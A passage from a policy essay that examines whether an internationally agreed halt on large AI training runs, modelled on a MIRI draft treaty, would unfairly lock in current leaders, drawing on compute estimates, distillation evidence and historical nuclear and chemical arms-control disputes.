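| New runs capped at 10²⁴, larger models retired | up to 10²⁴ | up to 10²⁴ | up to 10²⁴ | about 1 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

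If training is capped at 10²⁴ and old models are kept, neither A nor B may train a model as large as the one it already has, so their order is fixed. C can train a model ten times as large as its current one. If B has published its weights, C can do better still by downloading B's model, which would cut A's lead over C to a factor of 125 without any training.

A cap of 10²⁷ would let B and C catch up lawfully, but only if they had the chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, A would reach the cap in about nine and a half months, B in eight years and C in forty. In the meantime, A's ratio to B would double to 250 to 1. The cap would also permit A's next model, which a halt is supposed to prevent.

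If the larger models were retired, A and B would lose their best systems and C would lose nothing. All three could then train new models up to the cap, which would take A seven hours, B three days and C two weeks. A's new model would probably still be somewhat better because A's engineers know more, and A could run ten times as many copies as B. Retirement would also work badly on published models, because copies would survive. If A's old model was secret and B's was public, B could end up ahead.

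A, B and C obey the same rule in every version of the halt, but A's ratio to B can still be anything from 250 to 1 down to equality. The ratio depends on the level of the cap and the treatment of old models, and identical wording doesn't determine either.

### Why compute ratios are not capability ratios

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that each further increase in compute improves a model less than the last. They expect that even companies able to scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage. A's model is trained with 125 times the compute of B's. If every tenfold increase cut prediction errors by 10 per cent, A's model would make about 20 per cent fewer errors than B's. It would make 32 per cent fewer than C's at first, and 25 per cent fewer once C had trained up to the 10²⁴ cap.

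Experience so far is broadly consistent with this. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, took about a tenth as much compute to train, though the figure for o1 is a guess. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

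The apparent size of the gap also depends on the measure, so a diplomat could find figures to call it either trivial or enormous. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that accuracy on a test can't exceed 100 per cent, so a follower who keeps improving must eventually draw close to the leader. The length of task that a model can complete has no such ceiling, and a lead measured that way could keep growing. For China and the United States, the Stanford index quoted in Global Times gave a gap of 2.7 per cent. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one scored 47. New models and a change in that index's method account for some of the difference.

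A cap on training also leaves states free to use as much computing as they like to run finished models. Suppose a model solves a task once in ten tries, and a computer can check each answer. If A has enough chips for 40 attempts and C has enough for only 4, A succeeds about 99 per cent of the time and C 34 per cent, using the same model. If both had ten times as many chips, both would nearly always succeed. So a gap in the number of chips matters most on hard tasks and for states with very few chips.

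### Better algorithms and the ban on finding them

Under a fixed cap, better algorithms and data are the main way a new model could equal A's old one. They would have to make each operation about 500 times as productive. Researchers disagree widely about how long that would take, partly because they measure different things.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from those gains. It estimates that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study for its range. *A Rosetta Stone for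 AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, and called the method quite unreliable.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how much less compute later models need to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. That is what matters to a follower. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought the method overestimated progress and read savings of only 16 to 26 times from several of the paper's capability levels, but also thought a threefold estimate was too low.

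| Source | Yearly saving in training compute | Time until a 10²⁴ run could match A's old model |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 13 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 9 to 3.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 10 times (median) | 2.7 years |
| MIRI | about 60 times | 1.5 years |

These times assume that the savings seen in large runs are also available under the cap, which may be too generous. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. Even after adding others from published work, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, while an earlier estimate for the whole period was 22,000-fold. Much of the difference seems to come from methods that save more in larger runs. Their experiments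 were far smaller than 10²⁴ operations, so it is unclear how much this would slow a follower under the MIRI cap.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to stop this algorithmic progress altogether. Its research ban applies equally to A's engineers and C's, but A already has its model, and better algorithms were the main lawful way for the others to match it. The ban therefore does more than the cap to make A's advantage permanent.

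The same article restricts advances in making AI chips and makes no exception for a country trying to learn what TSMC already does. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. If the CTB read the ban strictly, China's chip industry would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted.

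Supporters of the ban have a strong reply, at least about algorithms. A method that let C match A's old model within the cap would also let a cheat with a large hidden cluster build one far more capable. The halt would therefore no longer be a halt if it let followers catch up through better algorithms.

### Learning from the leaders' models

Followers can also learn from the leaders' existing models through distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another (CNAS, 2026). Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. So distillation can transfer a good deal of skill, but less of it to small models.

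Distillation can also take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, though the student must already be a decent model. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through that text with the larger student takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Under the MIRI draft, oversight begins at 10²² operations, so distillation on this scale would go unmonitored unless the CTB classed it as forbidden research.

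A halt would help a follower in one way, by giving it more time to learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI notes that copying a leader's innovation takes a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader advances further. Under a halt the leader would stop advancing, and B could study A's best model for years. But identical limits would not oblige A's companies to sell B access. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic's early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. Followers could still learn from the code these models write, which remains visible.

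In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how much China gains from following American laboratories closely. It started with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It then used work by IFP, a think tank, which puts the top American laboratories' compute at about 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely.

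The arithmetic is consistent, but evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk's author suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy older training data cheaply and hear which methods work. The author would also add two months to the American lead to account for models that companies hold back before release, which would put the present gap closer to nine months. Beren (2026), by contrast, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If Beren is right, China would be less than 13 months behind without American models to learn from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported had a very mixed impact.

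ChinaTalk's figures assume that the United States slows down alone while China remains free to train, so they don't predict the gap under a common halt. "Months behind" would also stop being a useful measure under such a halt. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. If both countries froze with China seven months behind, the first figure would grow to two years and seven months after two years, even though neither side's models had changed. By the second measure, China would not catch up for as long as the freeze lasted.

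The estimates are more useful for judging what followers would lose. The seven-month average gives little sign of a steadily closing gap, whereas Ma Jihua assumes that a halt would stop a competitor who was catching up. Recent reports suggest that the gap is wider than seven months. Tom's Hardware expects it to reach as much as nine months as Washington restricts chip rental and American companies block distillation. Tang Jie, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening, according to Epoch AI. If so, a halt in 2026 would keep China from falling further behind.

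That argument is weaker for a halt that lasts decades. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, when China might make enough advanced chips of its own. A long halt would take that chance away from China even if every state faced the same limits.

### What the leader gives up

Some defenders of a halt reverse the complaint, arguing that the leader loses most because it gives up the next advance. Scher and colleagues list as one drawback of their own plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

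In the worked example, A gives up the most training. Its chips could reach the 10²⁴ cap in seven hours and would spend most of the year running old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about five times a year. If that growth continued, they would use about 3,000 times as much by 2030. A might have managed part of that growth, but C, with 2,000 chips, couldn't have attempted it.

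A couldn't do much to improve its old model either, because the MIRI draft would limit further training to 10²³ operations a run, 0.02 per cent of what A used to train the original model. Leading laboratories now put much of their effort into such training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it would rise from about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026.

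But A still has a model that no other state may equal, so "cedes" is too strong a word for the early years of a halt. How much A loses depends on how it expected to compare with its rivals without one. Epoch AI thinks that the laboratories with the most chips may soon pull ahead of the others by using their own models to speed up research. A would lose a great deal by stopping if it expected to pull ahead this way, but it would benefit if it feared that B was about to overtake it.

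Amodei expresses this second kind of fear in a passage that Qian quotes, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Identical limits would remove that danger by stopping the Chinese projects too. The leader's sacrifice is therefore weak evidence against a cartel in the economist's sense, since members of such a cartel also give something up to be safe from one another.

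States with no prospect of leading, such as C, would lose something different. In three months, C's chips could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than B's best model took, but the 10²⁴ cap would forbid it. C's companies would also lose the better models they might have rented from A or downloaded from B, and with them the chance to learn from each new release.

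## Arms treaties with equal rules that were still called discriminatory

Diplomats have argued since 1946 over rules that would bind every state alike but leave the leaders ahead. Unlike the NPT, these treaties and proposals banned the same things for everyone, but some governments still called them discriminatory. They objected to the order in which steps would be taken, what the leaders had already learned or stockpiled, or what the leaders refused to sell.

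### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, set out the terms in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, in every country including the United States, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Once the plan was fully carried out, all states would have had the same rights and none would have had atomic bombs.

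The inequality was in the timetable. Control would take effect in stages, and one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working and included punishments for violators. It would also release its technical knowledge in stages. If the scheme broke down partway, the Soviet Union might already have disclosed its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs.

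Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government summary posted online by ICAAD, a human rights group. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they came from a wish to give one country a monopoly. He argued that a full system of control would take time to work out even if the talks went smoothly, and that the Americans were meanwhile making more bombs, which served to put political pressure on other nations.

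Gromyko also insisted that the great powers keep their veto over sanctions, though he was willing to let the inspection body make some decisions by majority vote. That was arguably a more equal offer than MIRI's November 2025 agreement, under which either leading state can block a challenge inspection of its own territory. He was less accommodating later, in March 1947, when he said that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He added that international management, taken to its logical conclusion, would have countries splitting the profits by share, which comes close to describing an economic cartel.

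The American side replied that a ban without inspection would leave the states that obeyed it exposed to those that cheated. A December 1946 telegram from Gromyko to Moscow contains this argument (Wilson Center). Gromyko had made it easier to believe in July by saying that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). The United States was also demobilising its army quickly and saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history. Each order of steps put most of the risk on one side. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States could have destroyed its bombs before any inspector could say whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

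The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

An AI halt would cause the same dispute if the leading states promised to stop training only once inspections worked well. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring large training runs to stop on the first day.

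### India and the test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all parties from conducting nuclear explosions of any size and subjects them to the same monitoring network and inspection procedure. India had called for such a ban in 1954 but rejected the treaty negotiated in 1996.

The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and India only one, in 1974. On 20 June, Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament, the body negotiating the treaty, that the draft left loopholes that would let the nuclear-weapon states keep refining their arsenals at test sites and in laboratories. She said they had continued testing during the negotiations partly to gather data for computer models that would preserve their capabilities into the distant future. In her view, the draft was merely a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty",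 "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament.

Ghose was more specific on 20 August, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She named three substitutes for explosions: computer simulation based on past tests, laser experiments, and subcritical tests, which put nuclear material under extreme pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. She argued that these would lead to a new generation of weapons even under the ban. She compared the treaty to the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, which had little effect on weapons development because the leading powers could test underground. By her account, the nuclear powers had said for years that they needed explosions to keep their weapons safe and reliable, and they agreed to stop when explosions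 had become only one of several technologies available to them.

This objection would apply to a compute cap if the leading laboratories accepted the cap just as better algorithms were making very large training runs unnecessary. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would partly answer the objection, because they also cover research on such algorithms.

India wanted the treaty to cover the substitutes too. Its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said at a briefing reported by the United Nations (1996) that India required the treaty to commit states to eliminating nuclear weapons within a set time and to end all weapons development, whether or not it used explosions. He also said the treaty should not allow the nuclear powers to build more weapons, which he thought the NPT did. Ghose said that India wasn't demanding particular dates, only a commitment that would start negotiations.

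Other governments shared the technical complaint. In the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), Sirous Nasseri of Iran said that a treaty allowing simulations and subcritical tests was not comprehensive. He also opposed permanent seats for nuclear-capable states on the treaty's executive council, and in August he complained that the last negotiations had moved behind closed doors, with only a few states taking part. According to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), Pakistan also said that the draft banned only explosions, but thought it would still significantly restrain weapons development.

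Pakistan's view has considerable merit. A simple bomb can work without a test, as the one dropped on Hiroshima did, but a military would probably hesitate to deploy an advanced new design that was untested. The ban therefore places some limit on the advanced states, even if they have better laboratories. A speaker quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, argued that the treaty would block new weapons designed to use small nuclear explosions and help sustain the trend towards smaller arsenals.

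The conference worked by consensus, so India could block the text there. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. In the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Shah said his government had not lobbied for votes and was prepared to stand alone.

India also objected to how the treaty would take effect. Article XIV requires 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify the treaty first. Ghose said the negotiators had rewritten the article after India announced its refusal, clearly to impose obligations on India. Pakistan insisted on keeping the requirement, arguing that letting one nuclear-capable state opt out would "kill all hope" of a global ban. Mexico's Antonio de Icaza had warned in June that a list of this kind could let a single state delay the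 treaty for unrelated reasons. He also thought it could be called discriminatory, because it made some states' interests more important than others'.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force, and India is only part of the reason. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that waited for every leading state to ratify would likewise let any one of them hold up the rules for everyone.

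### Pakistan and the cut-off treaty

The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty is the closest parallel to a cap on new AI training. It would ban every state from producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. The non-nuclear-weapon states already accept such a ban under the NPT, so the new duties would fall almost entirely on states with nuclear weapons. For most of the world, the treaty would reduce an old inequality. But states would keep the material they had already produced, whether it was enough for thousands of bombs or a few dozen.

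According to the Acronym Institute, Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted the talks to cover these stocks even before there was a negotiating mandate, while the five nuclear-weapon states, Israel and India wanted to deal only with future production. In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, found a mandate that both sides could accept. It called for a non-discriminatory and verifiable treaty, did not say whether the treaty would cover stocks, and left delegations free to raise the matter later. The Acronym Institute judged that the mandate "fudged the issue" because some governments wanted progress to show at that year's NPT conference. After the test ban dispute, it predicted that such fudges would no longer work.

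In 2009 the conference agreed on a work programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan then refused the consent needed to carry it out. Pakistan has argued since then that a ban on future production alone would freeze its disadvantage against India. It also objects to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 decision to let its members sell nuclear fuel to India, although India was outside the NPT. Pakistan says imported fuel for power stations frees India's own uranium for bombs. The conference has not yet negotiated a text, and Pakistan still wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks.

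A small calculation shows that these arguments pull in different directions. Suppose one rival has material for 200 bombs and the other for 100.

| Over the next ten years | Larger state | Smaller state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop production | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| Each adds enough for 10 bombs a year | 300 | 200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The larger adds 30 a year, the smaller 10 | 500 | 200 | 2.5 to 1 |

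A cut-off in the production of nuclear bomb material harms the smaller state's relative position only if that state would otherwise have narrowed the ratio between the two stockpiles. If India is about to produce much faster, as Pakistan fears, a cut-off would keep Pakistan from falling further behind, just as an AI halt might protect China. Pakistan's refusal is easier to understand if it wants a certain number of bombs regardless of how many India has, or if it hopes to be offered nuclear fuel on the same terms as India.

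A cap on new training that leaves old models in use would resemble the cut-off treaty, which would ban new production of plutonium for weapons but leave existing stocks in place. State B in the earlier example could therefore make almost the same argument as Pakistan.

AI models differ from plutonium in some ways that help the followers. If India gave Pakistan a kilogram of plutonium, India would have a kilogram less, but a company can copy a model for another country and keep its own. Leaders could therefore close much of the gap in models and still use their own, although they would lose their advantage. Followers can also pay to use a leader's model, while there is no rental market for plutonium. However, copying makes existing models harder to eliminate. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before its owner dilutes or buries it, but they can't be sure that no copy of a deleted model survives.

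The followers' complaint is also stronger for AI than for plutonium, because a fixed gap in AI could produce growing differences in wealth and knowledge. A strong model can bring its owner income and help its scientists every day. A stock of plutonium earns nothing, so India's old stock would not make Pakistan poorer each year, and a state with 100 bombs may deter a neighbour with 200 well.

Age also affects the two stocks differently. Weapons plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, whereas an AI model can lose much of its market value in a year, mainly because somebody trains a better one. A halt would forbid that training, so the leaders' old models would keep much of their value while they had no lawful equal, even as their knowledge of events went out of date and the chips they run on wore out.

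### The chemical convention and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party and requires states to destroy existing stocks as well as stop production. Its inspection rules are the same for all parties, apart from the exemptions that Congress wrote into American law. Russia and the United States declared by far the largest stocks. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the original deadline.

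In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a less equal version of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States would keep the last 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every state able to make them had joined. This resembled Baruch's timetable. Developing countries objected that it would create two classes of state, as the NPT had. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991, and negotiators finished the treaty the following year.

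Developing states still complained about supplies. In 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, Australia brought together a group of mostly Western governments to coordinate their export controls. Iraq had bought much of what it needed to make the weapons from Western companies. Members of the Australia Group require licences for chemicals and equipment that could help make weapons, many of which are also used to make pesticides, plastics or medicines. The group has no treaty, and its members choose whom to admit.

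Critics argued that these controls conflicted with Article XI of the convention, which bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Iran led the criticism, joined at various times by Cuba, Pakistan and India. They asked why a state that had renounced chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspectors should still face special controls from a group it didn't belong to. In August 1992 the group's members had promised to review their measures, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied, but they kept the licensing system after the convention came into force.

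The group argues that Article I forbids parties to help anyone make chemical weapons, so a government must check who is buying, even when the buyer has joined the treaty. Syria made this argument more convincing. It joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chlorine and sarin after joining. Iran's position was still understandable. Many Iranians had died from weapons that Western exports helped Iraq make, and the controls adopted in response then applied to Iran.

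India joined the Australia Group in 2018. Membership gave it a voice in controls it had once criticised, but did not help the states still excluded. This supports the supply complaint against an AI halt, because even under a treaty with identical limits and inspections, the countries that make advanced chips could go on coordinating their exports outside it. They would probably cite the danger of cheating as their reason.

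### What membership shows about equal rules

If equal rules made treaties more acceptable, treaties that had them should have attracted states that refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Total membership is a poor test of this.

| Treaty | Same prohibition for all? | Existing holdings | Membership | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No | Five states keep their weapons | About 190 states | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal |
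| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Every party destroys its weapons | 193 states | Egypt, North Korea and Israel, which has signed but not ratified |
| Test ban | Yes | States keep weapons and test data | 187 signed and 178 had ratified by 2024 | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed |
| Cut-off treaty | Yes, as proposed | Unsettled | None, since there is no text | Pakistan blocks the talks |

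The NPT has almost as many members as the chemical convention, so a treaty evidently doesn't need equal rules for nearly every state to join. Most signatories of the test ban also gave up very little, because the NPT had already forbidden them to make a nuclear device. We can infer little from their signatures about how a state with something to lose would respond to equal rules.

India and Pakistan are more informative because both refused the NPT but joined the chemical convention. In her June speech rejecting the test ban, Ghose described the chemical and biological weapons treaties as the right way to deal with weapons of mass destruction and said the world was "a safer and better place" with them. India ratified the chemical convention shortly before the General Assembly voted on the test ban. It then declared chemical weapons it had previously denied having, and finished destroying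 them in 2009. Brazil, which had called the NPT an affront to its sovereignty, joined the chemical convention in 1996 and the NPT only in 1998.

This is fairly good evidence that equal treatment helped, though other things also differed. Chemical weapons were far less valuable to India than a nuclear option, so giving them up was easier. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which gave countries with large chemical industries a commercial reason to join. Equal terms have not been enough for Egypt, which refuses to join while Israel stays outside the NPT, so the inequality it objects to is in a different treaty.

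The nuclear test ban treaty set the same rules for every state but let the nuclear powers keep their existing weapons, and neither India nor Pakistan signed it. An AI cap that allowed old models to remain in use would be closer to the test ban than to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required members to destroy their stockpiles. The comparison can't show how much of the difference in participation came from the treatment of existing weapons and how much from the weapons' usefulness.

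### Whether the objectors meant it

American officials thought India's demand for disarmament was an excuse. Stephen Ledogar, the US disarmament ambassador, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, told the conference that the threat to the treaty "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control". Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms* quotes an Indian official replying that the agency was not being smart enough in dismissing India's arguments.

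In the August meeting, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, called India's demand for a disarmament timetable "a transparent device" to avoid the treaty. He said India had not asked for a timetable when it sponsored the 1993 resolution that led to the talks. He added that India had rejected Pakistan's proposals for regional limits, saying it could accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear powers, and was now rejecting a global measure. Pakistan supported a timetable but thought it unrealistic to make one a condition of the test ban.

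India had been open about wanting to keep its nuclear option. Ghose said in June that India could accept no restraint on its capability while other countries refused to eliminate their weapons, and that its neighbours were continuing their own programmes. India used that option in May 1998, when it tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. But the nuclear powers never offered a treaty with a real commitment to disarmament, so the tests don't show that India would have refused one.

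India's other choices only partly fit the principle that Ghose defended. It gave up its chemical weapons under a treaty that required everyone to do so. But on the cut-off treaty, it sided with the nuclear powers in wanting to exclude existing stocks, while Pakistan demanded that the talks include them. India evidently objected less to preserving a lead when the treaty would have left its own stock alone.

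Pakistan's record has a similar weakness. Akram said his government was ready to endorse the test ban despite its faults, but Pakistan has never signed it. Pakistan also continued to produce material for bombs while it blocked the cut-off talks, so it benefited from the delay whether or not it believed its argument about stocks.

The evidence on the Soviet Union includes internal documents as well as speeches. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed adding permanent international control to the Soviet plan, and Stalin agreed. The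 change may have been mainly for show. Some forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

Gromyko probably argued for an immediate ban on behalf of a government that would not have kept to one. But his criticism of the American timetable was accurate, because the timetable let the United States keep its bombs until the end. A government with a secret training programme could raise the same kind of objection to an AI halt coalition, and exposing the programme would not answer it.

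Complaints from states without a nuclear weapons option are easier to take at face value. Mexico had no bomb programme and had led the effort to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, so it had no obvious reason to want the test ban to fail. It signed and ratified the treaty, but it shared the worry that the ratification rule favoured certain states.

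## Whether the remaining gap justifies the charge, and what terms would reduce it

A government can sincerely call a treaty unfair and still be wrong. If the leading AI states accepted identical limits and inspections, the other states' main remaining complaint would be that the leaders were ahead when the halt began and would stay ahead. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether fairness is judged by the rules themselves or by where they leave each party.

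Suppose a valley's river is running dry, so its council forbids new wells. The ban is the same for every farmer, but one with three wells keeps them all, while one with none has to buy water from a neighbour. The farmer without a well can't say the council treated her differently, but she can ask why it limited new wells and not the amount of water each farm pumps.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald distinguishes fairness from justice in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013). Fairness means treating like cases alike, without bias, and justice means distributing benefits and burdens equitably. By these definitions, the ban on wells is fair but may be unjust. The same is true of a cap on new AI training that lets everyone keep their old models.

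### The case against an inherited gap

Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister when India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. He defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), arguing that India's security required either disarmament by everyone or "equal and legitimate security for all". He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the UN Security Council safer. He also counted the states protected by another country's weapons, and concluded that only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He therefore objected to how much security each state ended up with, as well as to the wording of the NPT.

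Singh objected especially to making the NPT permanent. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. He wrote that India could have kept a nuclear option without building weapons if the world had not formally legitimised the existing arsenals.

He was justifying something his government had already done, and the last part of his essay is headed "Join the Club". He did repeat India's call for a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons. But admitting India to the club would do nothing for the states still outside, so his argument supports disarmament better than it supports India's bomb.

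Tannenwald disputes the claim that such complaints are a cynical excuse for seeking the bomb, because states that aren't seeking one make them too. Some of these states hold back cooperation as a result. Many refuse stronger inspections because they think the burden would again fall on them. She thinks unequal rules can be legitimate if they rest on a principle, and in the NPT the principle was that the inequality would one day end. That end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". In her view, the treaty lost legitimacy because it turned from a plan for changing the world into a way of managing it for the nuclear powers.

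In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), Harald Müller, then head of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, gave a psychological reason for taking such complaints seriously. He drew on fields from brain research to experimental economics to argue that people become angry when they are denied what they see as a just claim, and that their anger can destroy cooperation that would have benefited them. In *Between Power and Justice*, he argued that the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm violated a principle of justice in the NPT. Like Tannenwald, he thought the remedy was a credible process of disarmament.

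There is some evidence on the other side. Tannenwald concedes that the NPT has lasted for decades amid constant complaints, so some of the complaints may be empty talk. According to an essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, people discuss the nuclear gap in moral terms more than they have discussed gaps in other technologies. One reason may be that countries that came late to steel or railways were generally free to build their own. A lead is easier to accept when others are free to try to overtake it than when the law protects it, and an AI halt would give the current leaders that legal protection.

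How the leaders got ahead also matters. American laboratories owe their lead partly to earlier work and investment, and partly to export controls that kept chips from their Chinese rivals. China has a stronger claim to relief from the part due to export controls, since the United States created it deliberately.

### The case for accepting an unequal order

Joseph Nye ran American non-proliferation policy under President Carter and wondered at the time whether he was morally justified. His book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) argued that unequal possession of nuclear weapons could be acceptable if it lowered the danger to everyone and if the nuclear states did not abuse their position.

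Nye returned to the subject in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023). He argues that if more states had the bomb, accidents would be more likely and crises with many players would be harder to manage. A state close to getting the bomb would also enter a "valley of vulnerability", in which it and its neighbours might be less safe than before. He accepts the existing arsenals on condition that their owners use them only for self-defence, never treat them as normal weapons, spare innocent people as far as possible, reduce the risk of war and rely on the weapons less over time.

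Gary Bass attacks the complaint about "nuclear apartheid" more directly in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020). He treats it as an argument from consistency, which holds that if one country may have the bomb, so may the others. He replies that one person's lies don't entitle everyone else to lie, and that most societies restrict dangerous things, such as morphine, to people who can handle them. He adds that it isn't obvious that a country is better off with the bomb. He remarks that if the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962, no foreigner would have complained about being denied the same fate.

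Bass also applies his standard to the nuclear powers, and finds that their reasons for keeping their arsenals are often poor. He thinks they have a duty to the rest of the world to handle the weapons responsibly and work seriously towards disarmament. The scholar William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly wrote that the acknowledged nuclear powers held their weapons as "a temporary trust".

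So Tannenwald and Nye disagree less than their titles suggest. Tannenwald could accept a temporary inequality that had a principled basis, and Nye would reject one that its beneficiaries abused. They differ mainly over whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. A coalition that wanted to use Nye's argument for an AI halt would therefore need to define abuse and let someone other than the leading AI states judge whether it had occurred.

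### Whether a shared danger excuses the gap in AI

The nuclear argument has to be changed before it applies to AI. The NPT denies most states the same weapons that endanger everyone. In an AI halt, the main danger comes from superintelligence, which nobody has built, while the capability gap is in existing models, which the MIRI agreement would let companies keep running and selling. Bass's remark about 1962 applies well to superintelligence, since no country would envy a rival for having the system that destroyed it, but it applies poorly to a model that writes software and helps with research, because most countries would be better off with one.

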